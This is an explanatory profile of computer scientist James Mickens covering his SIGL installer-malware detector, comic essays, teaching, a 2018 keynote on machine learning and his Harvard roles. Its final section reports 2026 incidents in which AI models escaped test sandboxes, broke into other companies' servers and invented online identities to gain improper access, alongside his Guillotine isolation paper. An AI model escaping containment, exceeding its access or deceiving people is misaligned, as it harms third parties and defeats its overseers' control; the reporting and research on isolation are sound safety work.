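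In 2017, attackers broke into the computers of the developers of CCleaner, a popular program for deleting unneeded files, and inserted their own code into the official version. People tend to trust installers from official sources, and users downloaded this one 2.27 million times before anyone noticed.

SIGL (pronounced "seagull") uses a computer's activity logs to build a graph of the programs that run during an installation, the files they touch and the network connections they open. Installers create many temporary files with meaningless names, so SIGL splits each file path into its parts. A new file in a known folder then still partly matches earlier files.

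An autoencoder, a type of neural network, then processes the graph. It compresses the description of each running program into a code, taking account of what led up to it, and reconstructs the description from that code. The researchers trained it only on harmless installations, so it reconstructs ordinary steps well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error serves as a measure of suspicion. If the errors exceed a threshold set from other harmless installations, SIGL raises an alarm and ranks the programs that look most suspicious. This method needs no labeled examples of attacks, which change constantly.

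The researchers used records from workstations at NEC Labs America, a corporate laboratory, and tested SIGL on 625 malicious installers for 20 programs, including Firefox, Skype and Dropbox. They had found only six of these installers in circulation and made the rest by combining real malware with ordinary installers. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified and recall is the share of attacks detected.

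| System | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGL | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| StreamSpot (research system) | 97% | 52% | 72% |
| Frappuccino (research system) | 95% | 12% | 51% |
| NEC's commercial tool | 7% | 59% | 90% |

The commercial tool flagged 9,240 events, but its figures are not strictly comparable with SIGL's because it judges single events rather than whole installations. SIGL gave 42 false alarms, which Han and colleagues compare with a total of more than 1,000 installations that appears to include the malicious ones. Their breakdown by program lists 488 harmless installations in the test, and by that count about one in twelve set off an alarm. A company's security staff could still manage that rate, particularly with a ranked list to start from, but it is less impressive than 96% accuracy suggests.

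New versions of a program were a harder test, because SIGL had learned only the old ones. It caught all 19 malicious installers and wrongly flagged three of the 19 harmless ones. The researchers also disguised malicious programs to resemble harmless ones, which made no difference for most of the 20 programs. They did not test an attacker with full access to the model, because they considered this rare in practice.

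### Teaching and conference service

Mickens teaches subjects closely related to his research. Harvard lists him as teaching Operating Systems, Systems Security, and Systems Programming and Machine Organization at various times between 2020 and 2024. The operating systems course covers the software that shares a computer's processor and memory among programs. In the security course, students study practical attacks on modern systems and how careful design can prevent them.

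Mickens prepares for an audience with some care. When Gibson interviewed him, Mickens was comparing how two stand-up comedians build their jokes. He said that explaining your work well is "building a universe for people to inhabit with you". He takes the same approach in the classroom.

In May 2022 he became a Harvard College Professor. The title, which dates from 1997, is held for five years, so his term should run until 2027. It comes with money for research or other scholarly work and either a semester of paid leave or a summer salary. He told Harvard SEAS that he had left Microsoft because he loved teaching, a simpler explanation than the one he gave Sriraman. He said he wanted students to have fun in class but still find the work demanding, and that he liked staying in touch with them after they graduated. He singled out his operating systems course because it gives students "a much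 deeper understanding of how their computers work".

Mickens co-chaired NSDI in 2021, fifteen years after he and Noble presented their work on availability there. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he often serves on the committees that select papers for leading conferences. He has also helped organise diversity workshops at several of these conferences and belonged to a USENIX committee on the inclusion of Black computer scientists.

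## Comic essays, talks and public roles on technology and AI, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 and 2014, while Mickens worked at Microsoft, he published comic essays in *;login: logout*, a supplement to the USENIX magazine *;login:*. Two of them, about systems programming and security research, make technical points that recur in his research.

### "The Night Watch": bugs that destroy the evidence

*The Night Watch* (Mickens, 2013) is about systems programmers, who write the software that other programs depend on, such as operating systems and the drivers that control devices. Mickens says he wants one in his gang when civilisation collapses, because a systems programmer "already lives in a world without law".

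The lawlessness mostly concerns memory. A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a pointer is a variable that holds one of those numbers, called an address. C++ lets a program read or write at whatever address a pointer holds. JavaScript and many other languages hide the addresses and manage memory automatically. Mickens supports such languages and does not want to write in C++, but he points out that somebody must still deal with pointers because the hardware uses them. Even his own browser, Atlantis, relied on Microsoft's .NET runtime, which systems programmers had to write.

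Mickens describes two memory errors. In the first, he looks through a copy of a crashed program's memory and finds a pointer with the value 7. This is almost certainly a mistake, because larger items of data usually belong at addresses divisible by four or eight, and operating systems normally keep programs out of the lowest addresses. A program that uses the pointer tends to crash at once, which shows where the trouble is. In the second, the address is right but the length is absurdly large, so the program writes over whatever lies beyond the correct place. It may seem to work until it tries to print "Hello world" and prints gibberish, long after the faulty instruction ran. Mickens had built Mugshot for a similar problem in web pages.

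The programmer may also have broken the tools needed to investigate. Mickens describes a network file system that kept crashing his group's machines. A colleague who worked on user interfaces suggested checking the logs, but Mickens's bug had disabled both the network and the file system, leaving nowhere to store them. "I HAVE NO TOOLS BECAUSE I'VE DESTROYED MY TOOLS WITH MY TOOLS," Mickens replied. The essay is unfair to interface designers because it presents choosing a font as their worst problem, though Mickens concedes that their work is useful.

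### "This World of Ours": defences that people will use

Mickens (2014) next criticized security researchers, in *This World of Ours*, for giving too much attention to exotic attacks and too little to what ordinary people should do. One of his examples is a remote attack on pacemakers, which he jokingly estimates threatens the 0.002% of people who have both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists. He wants an automatic way to make passwords that are strong and easy to remember.

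A security paper normally includes a threat model, which states who might attack and what they can do. Mickens reduces all threat models to two, Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not Mossad. A strong password will keep out a former partner who wants to read your email. Stopping criminals who want to send spam from your account also takes enough sense to ignore suspicious links. Nothing will stop Mossad, so Mickens sees no point in trying.

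This is good advice about passwords, but it leaves out attacks that reach ordinary people through somebody else's mistake. The people who downloaded the infected official version of CCleaner in 2017 had not been careless, and a better password would not have protected them. Mickens later worked on SIGL, a system for detecting that kind of attack.

His complaint about public-key cryptography is more technical. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The scheme fails if an attacker can pass off a false public key as yours, so somebody has to vouch for which key belongs to whom. Many papers simply assume that such an arrangement exists. Mickens goes through the candidates:

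- A large technology company could vouch for everyone, but many programmers dislike central control.
- People could vouch for the keys of those they know, in what cryptographers call a web of trust. To reach a stranger you then need a chain of people, and a reason to trust every link.
- Social networks could supply the chains, but their members include people like the airline passenger who asked Mickens why his laptop had stopped working after he spilled a whole soda on it.

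In 2014, central control was already working on a large scale for websites. Encrypted web connections depend on browsers accepting certificates from approved organisations. The objection is much stronger for messages between private individuals.

Mickens is equally doubtful about the labels used in information flow control. He says that programmers who name their variables "thing" and "thing2" will not maintain an elaborate system of labels, and will instead give everything "The God Label" so that the program compiles and they can go home. He wanted researchers to start from that behaviour. Five years later he and his co-authors took that approach with Riverbed, which does not use labels.

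### How he builds a talk

Mickens told Sriraman that when he prepares a talk, he first picks two or three things he wants the audience to remember. He then works out a story that leads to them and decides what each slide has to do for that story. He thinks about humour, graphics or anecdotes only after that. He said speakers often begin with these and forget the structure. Brian Noble's rule that every sentence must serve a purpose applies even more strictly to talks, because a listener can't go back over a bad sentence.

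To hold attention, Mickens borrows a technique from magicians, who avoid moving their hands in straight lines because viewers can guess where the hand will go. He tells stories that change direction abruptly and feature ridiculous characters, sometimes including himself. When Harvard gave him tenure in 2019, he wrote and published his own mock-grand announcement in the same comic persona.

Many of his keynotes have the serious aim of making systems researchers think about how their work affects society. He told Sriraman that they easily lose sight of this because they work so far below the applications. His example was high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Mickens complains that systems designers know many tricks for making it faster but seldom ask whether it benefits society. He could not think of a type of business that needed it to get funding,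 though its defenders would say that it makes trading cheaper for everyone.

### The 2018 keynote on machine learning

In August 2018 Mickens gave a keynote at the USENIX Security Symposium in Baltimore. In its title he asked why keynote speakers keep saying that security can improve, and answered that they make bad decisions in life and set a poor example. Boing Boing's *Here's the funniest, most scathing, most informative and most useful talk* (2018) praised how much technical detail he made accessible between the jokes.

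According to the technology publisher Packt, Mickens argued that developers were deploying systems they did not understand, and that machine learning was the clearest case. Few computer scientists understood the mathematics deeply, he said, and they had little incentive to learn it. He compared them to pupils in the egg-drop experiment, who try different packaging until an egg survives a 20-foot fall, then don't much care why it did. Similarly, a developer may have a model that works without knowing why a particular input produces a particular output.

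The security problem arises when developers connect such a model to something important, like a financial market or a hospital, and to the internet, where strangers can influence its inputs. Mickens had been more relaxed about this in 2013, when *The Night Watch* used an algorithm that mistakes a cat for an elephant as an example of a harmless bug that you can print out and laugh about at work.

One of Mickens's examples was Tay, a chatbot from his former employer, Microsoft. It was meant to learn language from people on Twitter, and it soon began to talk like a Nazi. Users caused this by talking to the bot, as its makers intended, and didn't have to break into it.

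Another case was the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It wrongly labelled Black defendants "high risk" at twice the rate of white defendants. No user was hostile, so a conventional security review, which looks for ways an attacker could misuse a system, would have found nothing wrong. Mickens therefore wanted a broader idea of security, in which developers also ask whether a system should allow an action and how that action could benefit society.

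Class Central's chapter list for the video, *Why Do Keynote Speakers Keep Suggesting That Improving Security Is Possible*, shows that he also discussed flashlight apps, software that detects gender from faces, and the Internet of Things (household and other devices connected to a network). He said the makers of these devices were repeating mistakes that network security experts already knew about.

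The chapter list includes the phrase "technological manifest destiny", after the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to spread across the continent. Mickens used it for three assumptions he attributed to developers: that technology is neutral and will therefore benefit everyone, that they should deploy it as fast as possible even if nobody knows how it works or what it will do to society, and that history has nothing to teach them.

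The assumption about neutrality combines two claims, that technology is neutral and that it leads to good outcomes. Someone can believe the first and still expect bad results, because those would depend on who uses the technology. Showing that a product did harm therefore refutes the second claim but not the first. The risk scores are better evidence against neutrality because the harm came from the scores themselves. They made one kind of error more often for one group than for another, so even a judge who followed them in good faith would have passed the difference on.

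A good reply to the rest of the argument is that people can test and monitor a system without understanding its insides. For example, a researcher can find the difference in error rates from the scores and a record of what the defendants did afterwards, without knowing the formula. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a similar case in September 2026 at a panel hosted by the Berkman Klein Center, though he was not responding to Mickens. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reported his view that evaluation is a solvable problem, provided that evaluators measure both how a system behaves and how it affects people. Ghosh also wanted the public to be able to report faults, since a fixed list of approved evaluators would miss some.

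Mickens's own research partly supports the reply, since Riverbed monitors code that outsiders haven't read, and he and his co-authors judged SIGL's neural network by its results. But testing takes time and covers only situations that somebody has thought of. Courts may also act on risk scores before there is evidence that the predictions were wrong. So the reply weakens his demand for understanding more than his objection to haste. He was speaking in 2018, about chatbots and scoring software, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

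### Roles at Harvard and the meaning of "director"

By the time of the keynote, Mickens was working with the Berkman Klein Center. He mentored in its Assembly programme, whose student fellows worked on disinformation in 2021. According to the centre, when he joined its board in September 2020, he was the only person who had mentored in all five rounds. He said he wanted the centre to look at technology from the perspectives of "socioeconomics, gender, and race" as well as engineering and law.

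He had a practical interest in this as co-chair of the diversity committee in Harvard's computer science department. He told Sriraman that bias in his field was now mostly subtle and became visible when one compared job applicants with those who got an interview. He also saw it in letters of recommendation, which in his experience tended to praise women and Black candidates for their pleasant personalities and white men for their technical brilliance.

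In 2021 he and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, took charge of the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which the centre set up for three years to study social media's problems and possible remedies. The Knight Foundation gave the centre $2 million that August to combat disinformation. By July 2025 Mickens was also faculty director of the Applied Social Media Lab, which builds software meant to support civil discussion and democratic participation. Zittrain was its faculty advisor. Outside the centre, Mickens has co-chaired Embedded EthiCS, which the Harvard Gazette (2024) described as an initiative to bring philosophers into computer science classrooms. It makes the habit of questioning, which he had found missing among developers in 2018, part of ordinary teaching.

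Mickens shares the title of director at the Berkman Klein Center with other members of its board, although Harvard University lists him simply as "Director". The 2020 announcement used "Directors" for all the board's members and named 14 besides him. The board sets the centre's priorities and makes the main decisions about money, research and staff. The title was still shared in December 2026, when the centre's *People* page described the law professor William Fisher as "a Berkman Klein Center Director" and Yochai Benkler as a faculty co-director.

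Zittrain has a more senior-sounding title, though its wording varies. The Berkman Klein Center called him faculty chair in 2020 and faculty director in 2025, while Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* called him co-founder and director in 2026. The executive director is Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser on AI policy, whose appointment the centre announced in 2025. He still held the post in September 2026. Katy Doyle, the managing director, runs operations and administration. Mickens is therefore accurately described as "a director", one of several professors who help govern the centre.

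In a May 2023 comment in *Nature*, Mickens joined Joseph Bak-Coleman, Zeynep Tufekci and others in calling for an international panel on digital technology. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research for governments but does none of its own. The panel could give governments a common account of the evidence on topics such as the effects of social media. However, much of the relevant data belongs to the companies whose products the panel would assess, a difficulty that climate scientists mostly do not face.

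### AI agents outside their test environments

In April 2025 Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali published *Guillotine*, a paper about isolating potentially dangerous AI models. Fifteen months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, during internal tests of the models' hacking abilities. The models had reached the internet and broken into other companies' servers, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI blamed rogue agents and later found evidence of more escapes, while Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that helped with the tests. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its own tests had invented online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies.

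Mickens discussed the incidents with the Harvard Gazette that week. He thought it "very commendable" that the two companies had published reports, since they could easily have kept quiet. He said their explanations were plausible, but the public lacked the detail to check the sequence of events or know whether anything was missing. Both companies had talked to outside security firms, which gives some reassurance but did not settle the matter for him.

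He saw a conflict over how much a company should publish about its sandbox. A detailed description could help someone trying to get past the sandbox, but security researchers have long held that a system becomes safer when more people can look for its faults. Outside inspectors who see everything and publish only their conclusions would reduce the conflict, though everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

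Mickens also said that researchers had known such escapes were possible. As recently as 2025, he recalled, some people had told his group that it was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". His own paper supports the claim for his group. In *This World of Ours*, however, he had laughed at colleagues who prepared for far-fetched attacks. The difference is in how many people could be hurt. The pacemaker attack threatened a handful of people with unusual enemies, while in 2026 he worried about a model breaking into the power grid or manipulating the stock market, which could quickly harm a great many. He accepted that more mundane AI risks also did harm.

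The *Gazette* summed up his position as a call for regulation that balances safety against the speed of development. In 2018 he had mainly criticised developers' habits, but by 2026 he also wanted rules for the companies.
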